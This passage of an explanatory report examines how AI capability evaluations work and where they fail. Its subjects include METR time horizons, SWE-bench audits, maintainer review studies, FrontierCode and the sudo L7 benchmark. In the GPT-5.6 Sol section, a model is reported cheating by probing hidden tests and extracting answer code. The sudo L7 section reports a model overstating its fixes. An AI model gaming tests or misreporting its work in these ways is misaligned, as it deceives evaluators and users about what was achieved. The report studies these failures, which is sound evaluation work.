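The group average is misleading, though, because it includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the oldest of the three models, which scored 2.2 on RPC and 3.2 on Secrets. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 6.8 and 6.0, and Opus 4.8 scored 6.6 and 6.0. Both of these models and Kimi K3, which anyone can download, passed on both programs, even after a correction for the number of tests. For GPT-5.5 Pro on RPC, the standard deviations were 0.4 for the model and 0.5 for the people, so the formula gives 0.1 − 1.8 × √(0.16/5 + 0.25/10), or about −0.3, which is well inside the margin. The three models that passed took about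 11 minutes per program, while the top people took 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets.

The choice of people also affected this comparison. The figures for all 48 participants imply an average of about 4.2 on RPC, so the frontier group that fell short of the top ten was a full point ahead of the average participant. The top ten were a demanding standard because Doria and colleagues selected them by their results on the same program, and some had probably been lucky as well as skilled.

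This is good evidence that the best models can match strong analysts on small puzzles, but weaker evidence about professional work. Both the people and the agents had to study the programs without running them, and real programs are often far larger. The two programs and their source code were also public before some of the models finished training, so Doria and colleagues could not rule out contamination.

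### Small samples and people who give up

Ten people were enough in that study because their scores were close together. When experts vary more, the average of a small group is a poor estimate of the average for experts in general. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the average of two experts' scores has a standard error of 10/√2, or about 7. Even if researchers knew the standard deviation in advance, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 14 points either way. They would need about 25 experts to have an 80% chance of showing that a model equal to the average expert is within 5 points of that average, even if they had measured the model's score perfectly.

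Srivastava and colleagues had two people per task and Jiang and colleagues had one, so we can't learn much from either study about how a typical professional would do on any single task. Adding more tasks can help show whether a result holds across different kinds of work, but if the same few people do them all, their particular strengths and weaknesses will still affect the result. Running the model more times helps even less, because it reduces only the uncertainty about the model.

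People who give up can distort a baseline of any size. Suppose ten engineers start a task, four abandon it, and the six who finish average 80 points. If researchers leave out the four, the human average is 80, and if they count them as zero, it is 48. A model that averages 65 is below the first figure but above the second. Neither treatment is always right, since some engineers stop because they are stuck and others for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, such as better-paid work. Researchers should record why people stopped and publish both figures. Cowley and colleagues suggest removing items that are so hard or frustrating that people stop trying. That makes the remaining scores more reliable, but it excludes some of the hardest work from the comparison.

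The same rules should apply to the model. The scores for Opus 4.8 in the AppSci-Bench comparison are averages of three successful builds, although the benchmark's main measure counts a failed build as zero. Leaving out failures can also distort a baseline that measures time instead of quality. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, builds this kind of baseline by timing paid contractors. An engineer who gives up after six hours has no finishing time, and leaving them out of the average usually makes the task look shorter than it is.

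## Measuring difficulty by how long the task takes a person

A benchmark score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing the questions, but most engineers have some idea of what a two-hour job involves. For this reason, METR times people on tasks, and its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed rating agents by their time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which an agent's predicted chance of success equals a stated figure, usually 50%.

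### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's main suite has 228 tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides them into 157 software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks from the HCAST collection, five research-engineering problems from the RE-Bench collection, and 66 small software actions that take a person less than a minute. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

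METR first works out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If three engineers finish in one, three and nine hours, the geometric mean is three hours and the ordinary average is 4.3. METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that have no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded.

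Next, METR runs the agent six times on each task, up to a limit on time and on the amount of text the model processes. It records only whether each run succeeded. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log<sub>2</sub> *h* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of task length changes the odds of success by the same factor, whether from one hour to two or from ten to twenty.

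Suppose an agent has a horizon of 11.3 hours and *b* is 0.6, a value assumed for this example. The base-2 logarithm of 11.3 is about 3.5, and that of 1 is zero. The agent's chance of success on a one-hour task is 1/(1 + exp(−0.6 × 3.5)), or about 89%. On a task that takes a person 40 hours, it is about 25%.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is ln(4)/0.6 doublings below 11.3 hours, or about 2.3 hours. The 99% horizon would be under four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could change the result. An employer who needs work to be right almost every time therefore can't learn much from the usual headline figure.

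### What the hours mean

The hours in an 11-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is for people, not how long the agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they often write code in one go and have to look up fewer things. An agent can also run for days without completing its task.

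Combining short tasks does not make a long one. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals another fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

The people METR times are skilled but new to the project. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelance contractor, and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need for equivalent work in their own job. If an engineer who knows the codebase would take a third as long as the people METR timed, an 11.3-hour horizon corresponds to less than four hours of that engineer's work. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. They come mainly from software, machine learning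 and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be very different.

Like the average score on FrontierScience, a 50% success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. METR checked this for GPT-5, when it estimated the model's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning it would therefore have helped with only some of the failures.

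### The trend and its revisions

In March 2025 METR reported that the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR predicted that if this trend continued, within five years agents would complete a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. The forecast made METR's chart of the trend famous, and METR has since revised the chart's underlying figures more than once.

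The biggest revision was Time Horizon 1.1, which METR released in early 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the descriptions or human completion times of 53 others. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring. METR also moved its tests to a different software platform, but this had a smaller effect than the task changes.

| | Original version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
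|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks that take people 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

These changes in doubling time have large effects on projections. A horizon that doubles every 165 days grows between four and five times in a year. One that doubles every 131 days grows about seven times, and one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17 times. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration comes from changing the test. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days.

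Time horizons for individual models are less certain than the trend. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that modelling assumptions matter more when models succeed on nearly all of the tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis from November, examined the uncertainty in the human times. Leaving out people who give up can make a task look too short, as the previous section described, and taking their failed attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, moved by less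 than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all the models alike shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. The reanalysis couldn't rule out that METR had timed stronger engineers on the harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look too short compared with the others and could distort the trend as well.

Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for a model. They estimated the shape of the relationship from the data and found it close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks that take a person 25 minutes were only slightly harder for models than tasks that take 3 minutes. A model whose horizon rose from 3 to 30 minutes had improved much less than one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to five hours,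 although both are tenfold increases. This mainly affects the earlier part of the chart, since the leading models passed 30 minutes long ago. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

The levels are also specific to this set of tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and cautioned that such horizons summarise results on one benchmark and are not universal properties of a model. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that very few tasks determined the results between two and four hours in the original version, and that most of them were cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore lengthen a model's horizon by training it on such contests, without making it much better at ordinary software work.

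### Running out of difficult tasks

By early 2026 the leading models could do most of the suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a January forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that the forecast had been much too cautious but advised against taking the 12-hour estimate literally.

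The interval was so wide because the suite has few long tasks, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. The other 26 times were estimates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five tasks in the suite take people 16 hours or longer. If an agent succeeds on nearly everything, a handful of results determines where the fitted curve crosses 50%. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Two models with measured horizons of 20 and 60 hours may therefore not really differ.

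METR has had to rely on other evidence since then. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But it sometimes misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from past trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. Relying on Anthropic for much of the evidence makes this assessment less independent than a time horizon.

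### GPT-5.6 Sol and the effect of cheating

A measurement can fail because the model cheats, as well as because there are too few hard tasks. In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same basic scaffold. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

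The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these runs.

| How the cheating runs count | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

To see how the gap can become so large, suppose an agent attempts a long task six times. It solves it honestly twice, fails honestly once, and cheats three times. Its success rate is 2 out of 6 if cheating counts as failure, 2 out of 3 if METR drops the cheating runs, and 5 out of 6 if METR counts them as successes. The suite has few long tasks, so several differences like this can move the 50% point from about a day and a half of work to nearly seven weeks.

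For someone deciding whether to give the model a job, 11.3 hours is the most useful of the three estimates because it counts cheating as failure, and a program that passes its tests by reading the answers is no use to the person who asked for it. But this figure may underestimate what the model could do without cheating, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Dropping the cheating runs would give a sound estimate only if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the interval for that estimate extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

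METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It notes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a different test might have produced a different rate. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information.

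### MirrorCode and projects that take weeks

One way to get more long tasks is to use whole programs. METR and Epoch AI developed a benchmark called MirrorCode, in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* lists 25 programs, including Unix utilities, tools for biological data and interpreters, which run code written in a programming language. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original on a set of tests, some of which the agent never sees. Epoch AI's leaderboard uses 15 of the medium and large programs. The agent writes each one in two programming languages and gets three attempts in each language.

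Agents have already completed some very large tasks in this benchmark. In April, Rein (2026) presented the preliminary results in *MirrorCode* as evidence that AI could do some coding tasks that take weeks. By July, according to the AI research newsletter Import AI (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 had rebuilt a program in 14 hours for $251, a task that METR and Epoch AI think would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, but that every model failed on the most complex programs. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Several stronger models have come out since Opus 4.7, so the best models would probably score above 56% now.

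The budget helps to explain these results. Many software benchmarks allow only $1 to $10 of computing per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. One run on MirrorCode lasted 19 days and cost $2,600, which is still much less than an engineer's pay for several weeks. An agent that runs out of money on a test with a smaller budget may be able to finish the task if allowed to spend more.

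MirrorCode doesn't show that Opus 4.7 has a time horizon of several weeks. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and one completed program can't establish that rate. The human times are also estimates, as the range from 2 to 17 weeks suggests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take an engineer weeks to months without AI, but nobody has timed engineers on them.

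The task also suits agents unusually well. The original program determines the correct output in every case, so the agent never has to ask a customer what they meant or decide which features to build. A model may also have seen the source code of a well-known utility during training. The result is most relevant to work such as rewriting an old program in a new language, where an employer has a working version and wants the same behaviour.

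### The objection that the tasks are unrealistic

MirrorCode's tasks are longer but just as tidy, and the most common objection to time horizons is that real work is messier. Engineers deal with vague requests, other people's preferences and results that no program can score. METR accepts much of this and describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than paid work. It says it made them self-contained so that they would be fair to both people and agents. In its original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks in the suite. In later work, their performance fell substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scores. METR therefore replies that the horizon measures one kind of difficulty consistently, and that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a professional's day of work.

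*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, was published on November 20. It includes more open-ended and much longer tasks than before, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Models continued to improve exponentially on work that a program can check, but they were weaker on tasks that required judgment. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

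Data from inside AI companies strengthen the objection. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's models do less well on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons from OpenAI's and Google's internal data with METR-style horizons for the same models. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also compares the internal figures with a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available in September. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

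However, Naam's METR-style figures are extrapolations from Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, not measurements by METR, and 26.7 hours is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its own suite. The comparison also uses the 80% horizon, which is very sensitive to requests that fail for reasons unrelated to their length, such as when an employee asks for something impossible or leaves out a fact that the agent cannot find.

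Suppose 15% of real requests are impossible for the agent with the 11.3-hour horizon, however short they are. To succeed on 80% of all requests, it must succeed on 94% of the others. By the earlier formula, its 80% horizon then falls from 2.3 hours to about 28 minutes, although its ability hasn't changed. Its 50% horizon falls by only about a third, from 11.3 hours to 7.5. If 20% of requests were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

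Such requests could explain some of the gap that Naam found, but real weaknesses in judgment and in handling unclear instructions probably explain some of it too. An employer can check which matters more by recording the agent's results on jobs of different lengths. If the agent fails nearly as often on ten-minute jobs as on three-hour ones, clearer requests may help more than shorter jobs.

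## Judging whether a model's code is good enough to use

An employer who records an agent's results on real jobs has to decide what counts as a success, and for code there are three common standards. The loosest requires only that the code pass a set of automatic tests. A stricter one requires the code to be good enough for a maintainer to merge. The strictest requires a senior engineer to approve of how the agent handled the whole request, including what it checked, what it warned about and whether it needed to write any code.

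### Passing the tests

From 2024 until early 2026, AI companies usually supported their claims about coding with a score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks based on bugs that twelve open-source Python projects had already fixed. A model's change succeeds if it passes all of the task's hidden tests. Some tests failed before the original fix and passed after it, so they check that the bug is gone. Others passed both before and after, so they check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

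Most of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small. Engineers who screened them estimated that about 90% would take less than an hour for someone who knew the codebase (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). For the 39% of tasks in the shortest time category, the original repairs changed five lines on average. Nearly half of all the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. Even a perfect score would therefore be evidence of skill at small, well-described repairs to well-known Python projects, not at designing a new system.

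The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI, which had created the Verified set, wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

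The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the hidden tests require a function named `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the bug report, so a correct repair that uses a different one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the report. For example, one original change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the model is given a description of only one.

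These faults limit how high a model can legitimately score. The 59.4% is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full set, so a model that failed only these would score 84%. The limit may be a little higher, since OpenAI calls the faulty tasks extremely difficult or impossible, but the best models were already close to it.

Some models had also seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for 15 turns per task to see what they remembered. Each could reproduce the original repair or details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its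 identification number.

Overly strict tests lower a model's score and contamination raises it, so no fixed adjustment can correct the score. Contamination helps most on the faulty tasks, where a model can't work out the requirements from the description. Small gains near the top of the scale are therefore especially hard to trust.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that recommendation within months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty. Agents investigated each of these, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200. Five engineers per task, working separately from the agents, counted 249 faulty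 tasks. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

Besides tests that are too hard, this audit found some that are too easy because they cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. The figures also imply that models were passing many of the broken tasks. A model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the broken ones would score about 70%, so one that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have done so through weak tests, lucky guesses about unstated requirements, or memory, and the score can't be used to tell these apart from good engineering.

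### Being fit to merge

Fair tests would still leave out much of what maintainers care about. In a March 2026 study, METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 pull requests by AI agents. Two maintainers worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed the code on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted it or requested changes. METR counted any change that failed the automatic tests as one a maintainer would have refused.

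Reviewers don't always agree, so a refusal doesn't prove that a change is bad. To measure this disagreement, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without revealing which ones they were. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these changes, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. A rate of 34% thus became 50%.

After this correction, the models' merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below their test scores on average, compared with 35 points without it. These gaps imply that the five models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, while maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the correction. Maintainers refused some changes over style or the project's conventions. They refused others because the change broke different code or failed to fix the reported bug, even though it had passed the tests.

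The correction is sensible but rough. Suppose a fraction *q* of a model's changes are good, and maintainers accept 68% of the good ones and a fraction *a* of the bad ones. The observed merge rate is then

0.68*q* + *a*(1 − *q*)

Dividing by 0.68 gives the right value of *q* only if *a* is zero. If maintainers mistakenly accept 10% of bad changes, an observed rate of 34% means that 41% of the changes are good, not 50%. The 68% is also uncertain, because it comes from 47 changes and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 81%. If the true figure were 55%, the gap would shrink to about 16 points, which is still large.

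The conditions favoured the human-written changes in one important way. Developers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it, and the human changes were the final versions that projects had accepted, while the agents got one attempt and no feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write code that maintainers would merge, and it thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. Other conditions favoured the agents. For example, METR told the maintainers not to expect the agents to write tests.

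The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point figure is weak evidence about models in late 2026, though the method is less dated. METR calculated that Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes on these tasks if success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes if a maintainer had to accept the code. Both figures are approximate because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but anyone who quotes a time horizon should say which standard it uses.

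### FrontierCode

Asking maintainers to review every change by every new model would be slow and expensive. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, instead had maintainers write down their standards in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the resulting benchmark. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for it based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task.

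Each task has a rubric that divides its criteria into blocking ones, which a maintainer would insist on, and others that affect quality but wouldn't prevent a merge. Several kinds of check decide whether a change meets them:

- Tests check that the new code works. If the agent has chosen different function names from the original developer, a language model can adapt the tests to fit, which avoids failures like the one in the pylint task.
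- The agent's own tests run on the old, faulty code, where they must fail. A test that passes on the faulty code would never have caught the bug.
- Limits on the files and number of lines that may change catch agents that rewrite unrelated code.
- A language model reviews qualities such as readability against written instructions.

A change that misses any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the rubric that it meets. If a model clears the blocking criteria in 60 of 100 attempts and earns an average of 80% of the marks in those 60, its average score across all 100 is 48%. The average score therefore cannot exceed the share of attempts that a maintainer would merge.

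One task shows what this catches that ordinary tests would miss. The agent has to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning, then printed the remaining lines directly to the screen. The output was correct, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had therefore made correct use of the function a blocking criterion.

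Maintainers can also write bad rubrics. Each maintainer therefore tests their rubric by trying to pass it with a deliberately incomplete solution, then with a valid solution that differs from the original. The rubric is too lax if the incomplete solution passes and too rigid if the valid one fails.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has 43% more blocking criteria than version 1.1 and larger tasks, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. The new criteria put more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent should infer without instructions. For example, if a report describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, and GPT-6 Astra's fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. The highest score so far is 49.1%,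 which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported for Fable 5.2 in November.

Some of the requirements may be stricter than those of real maintainers. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers had noticed subtle errors in the original. A model could therefore fail with code as good as what the project accepted at the time. This is reasonable for a benchmark meant to measure quality, but Fable 5.2's 49.1% doesn't predict how often projects would merge its work.

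Cognition has a commercial interest in the results because it also trains coding models, though it did publish a table in which its newest model, SWE-2, came sixth of eight. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promoted the model with a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, close to the leaders, but it scored only 23.9% on version 2.0. Version 2.0's harder tasks are a simpler explanation for the drop than overfitting to the older test. Kimi K3, the model Cognition built SWE-2 from, fell by about as much, from 44.2% to 17.7%, and SWE-2 led it by about six points on both versions.

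### Handling the whole request

FrontierCode grades the code an agent hands in. Senior engineers also have to question bad requests, warn people about risks and admit what they haven't checked. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) tests these skills with 60 tasks. The L7 in the title is the job grade of a staff engineer, compared with L3 for a junior engineer.

Engineers at staff level or above wrote the tasks, 38 of which use private code from three companies. The requests, such as "Make this faster" or "Can we safely cache this?", are short and leave a lot out. Ten rest on a false premise that the agent should correct. Depending on the task, the right response may be a code change, a review, a plan or an explanation of why the obvious solution would cause trouble.

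The rubrics contain 1,287 criteria, with a median of 22 per task. An agent fails the attempt if it misses any of the 374 most important ones that apply to its task. More than half of those 374 have nothing to do with whether the code works. In an example Heiner and colleagues made up to illustrate the format, a company's partners send it automatic messages about events and resend any that the company fails to process. An engineer asks the agent to report success even when processing has failed, so that the partners stop resending. To pass, the agent must either save the failed messages before reporting success, or do as the engineer asked and warn that messages may be lost.

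In one of the real tasks, the user asks the agent to fix a typo in a configuration file for Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and networks. Applying the one-line fix could make Terraform replace a load balancer, the component that distributes visitors among a website's servers, and might interrupt the service. Although the user asked only for the correction, the rubric checks that the agent notices this risk and warns the user before anyone applies the change.

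Agents can also write code that isn't needed. A user asked Opus 5.5 whether people could split a donation between several organisations in an app for charitable giving. Opus built a new interface and database structure, and all 267 of its tests passed, but the app could already split donations and Opus had come across the code that did it. Using the new code would have left the company with two systems to maintain for the same feature. A staff engineer would have pointed to the existing feature and asked what else the user needed.

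The benchmark includes tasks with and without hazards, which is a strength because a benchmark with only hazards would reward agents that object to everything. The rubrics also penalise false reassurance. In one task, a user asked for trustworthy fraud labels in a set of training data. Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it failed because its report began by saying it had fixed the labels, although known problems remained. Sonnet passed on that point because it described the one bug it had fixed and the problems it couldn't resolve without the actual data.

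Each model attempted every task three times. The results below are from November 2026, next to the FrontierCode 2.0 scores for the same models.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 score | sudo L7 pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 46.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 31.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 16.1% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 16.1% |
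| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 12.2% |

The percentages in the two columns measure different things, but the models rank in a similar order in both. GPT-6 Astra was close to Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode and 15 points behind it on sudo L7. That might mean GPT-6 Astra's code is stronger than its judgment or its reports, though chance could explain part of the difference. With only 60 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5.2 is plus or minus 7 to 13 points, depending on how much its results vary between attempts at the same task. Chance is unlikely to explain the 20-point improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2.

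A pass rate of about half may also make the work sound worse than it was. Each task has about six decisive criteria on average. If an agent met each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all six in 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53%, of its attempts. This is only a rough guide because real failures tend to occur together. Still, an agent can fail nearly half the time on sudo L7 while getting most of the important points right. The strict rule is appropriate for an unsupervised agent, since one unmentioned hazard can outweigh everything the agent did well, but an engineer who checks the work may still find a failed attempt useful.

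### How far to trust the rubric grades

A language model, GPT-6 Sol, grades the attempts. It reads the record of what the agent did, inspects and runs the code, and decides whether the agent met each criterion. To test whether models grade reliably, Heiner and colleagues compared three of them with a software engineer on 293 decisions. The models agreed with the engineer 85 to 86% of the time, about as often as a second engineer did (85%).

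This is encouraging, but the check covered only five tasks. GPT-6 Sol was not among the three models, although an internal comparison had rated it as good as the leading graders. When the three models were unanimous, the engineers saw their verdict before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree. Small disagreements also matter more when one missed criterion fails the whole attempt. If two graders agree on each criterion 85% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all six only 38% of the time. They may still agree on whether the attempt passes, since they could both fail it for different reasons, but Heiner and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

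The choice of tasks affects the scores more. Like the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, every task began with a case where a leading model had failed, which lowers the scores. An employer therefore can't use the 52.2% to estimate what share of ordinary requests Fable 5.2 would handle properly.

The agents also couldn't ask questions while they worked, only in the final report, which ended the attempt. This worked for the donation request, where a question was the right response, but it meant an agent could never get an answer and then finish the job. Agents that are good at using answers may do better at a real company than they did here, while others may do worse because a real company's requests often depend on conversations that the 60 tasks leave out.

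The benchmark's maker, Surge AI, also has an interest in the results. One of its job advertisements describes work with clients on the data and reward signals for training coding models. A test that the best models fail about half the time helps to sell such data, and a client could ask for training on similar tasks. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and the rubrics are unusually detailed. But the tasks are available only on request, so an outsider can't easily check whether the grading is fair.

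### Human engineers on the same tests

Heiner and colleagues give no scores for human engineers on sudo L7, and neither does Cognition for FrontierCode. The staff engineers who wrote the sudo L7 tasks decided what a good response would be, which is different from attempting the tasks under the same rules. Some staff engineers would surely miss a load balancer or announce a repair too confidently. By the same calculation as before, if they met each important criterion 95% of the time, they would pass about 74% of the tasks. A score of 52.2% alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether the TechRadar headline that likened Fable 5.2 to a "staff-level engineer" was too generous or roughly right.

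A much smaller test, the *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), does include human scores. It comes from Every, a media and software company whose shared document editor, Proof, had crashed repeatedly because several parts of the program could each overwrite the same document. Senior engineers redesigned the system, and Every then gave models the same starting code and asked them to redesign it too. The 100-point rubric rewards, among other things, removing the old system's code and proving that past failures won't return. Two human solutions scored 89 and 96. Claude Fable 5 scored 91 in June 2026, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 63.

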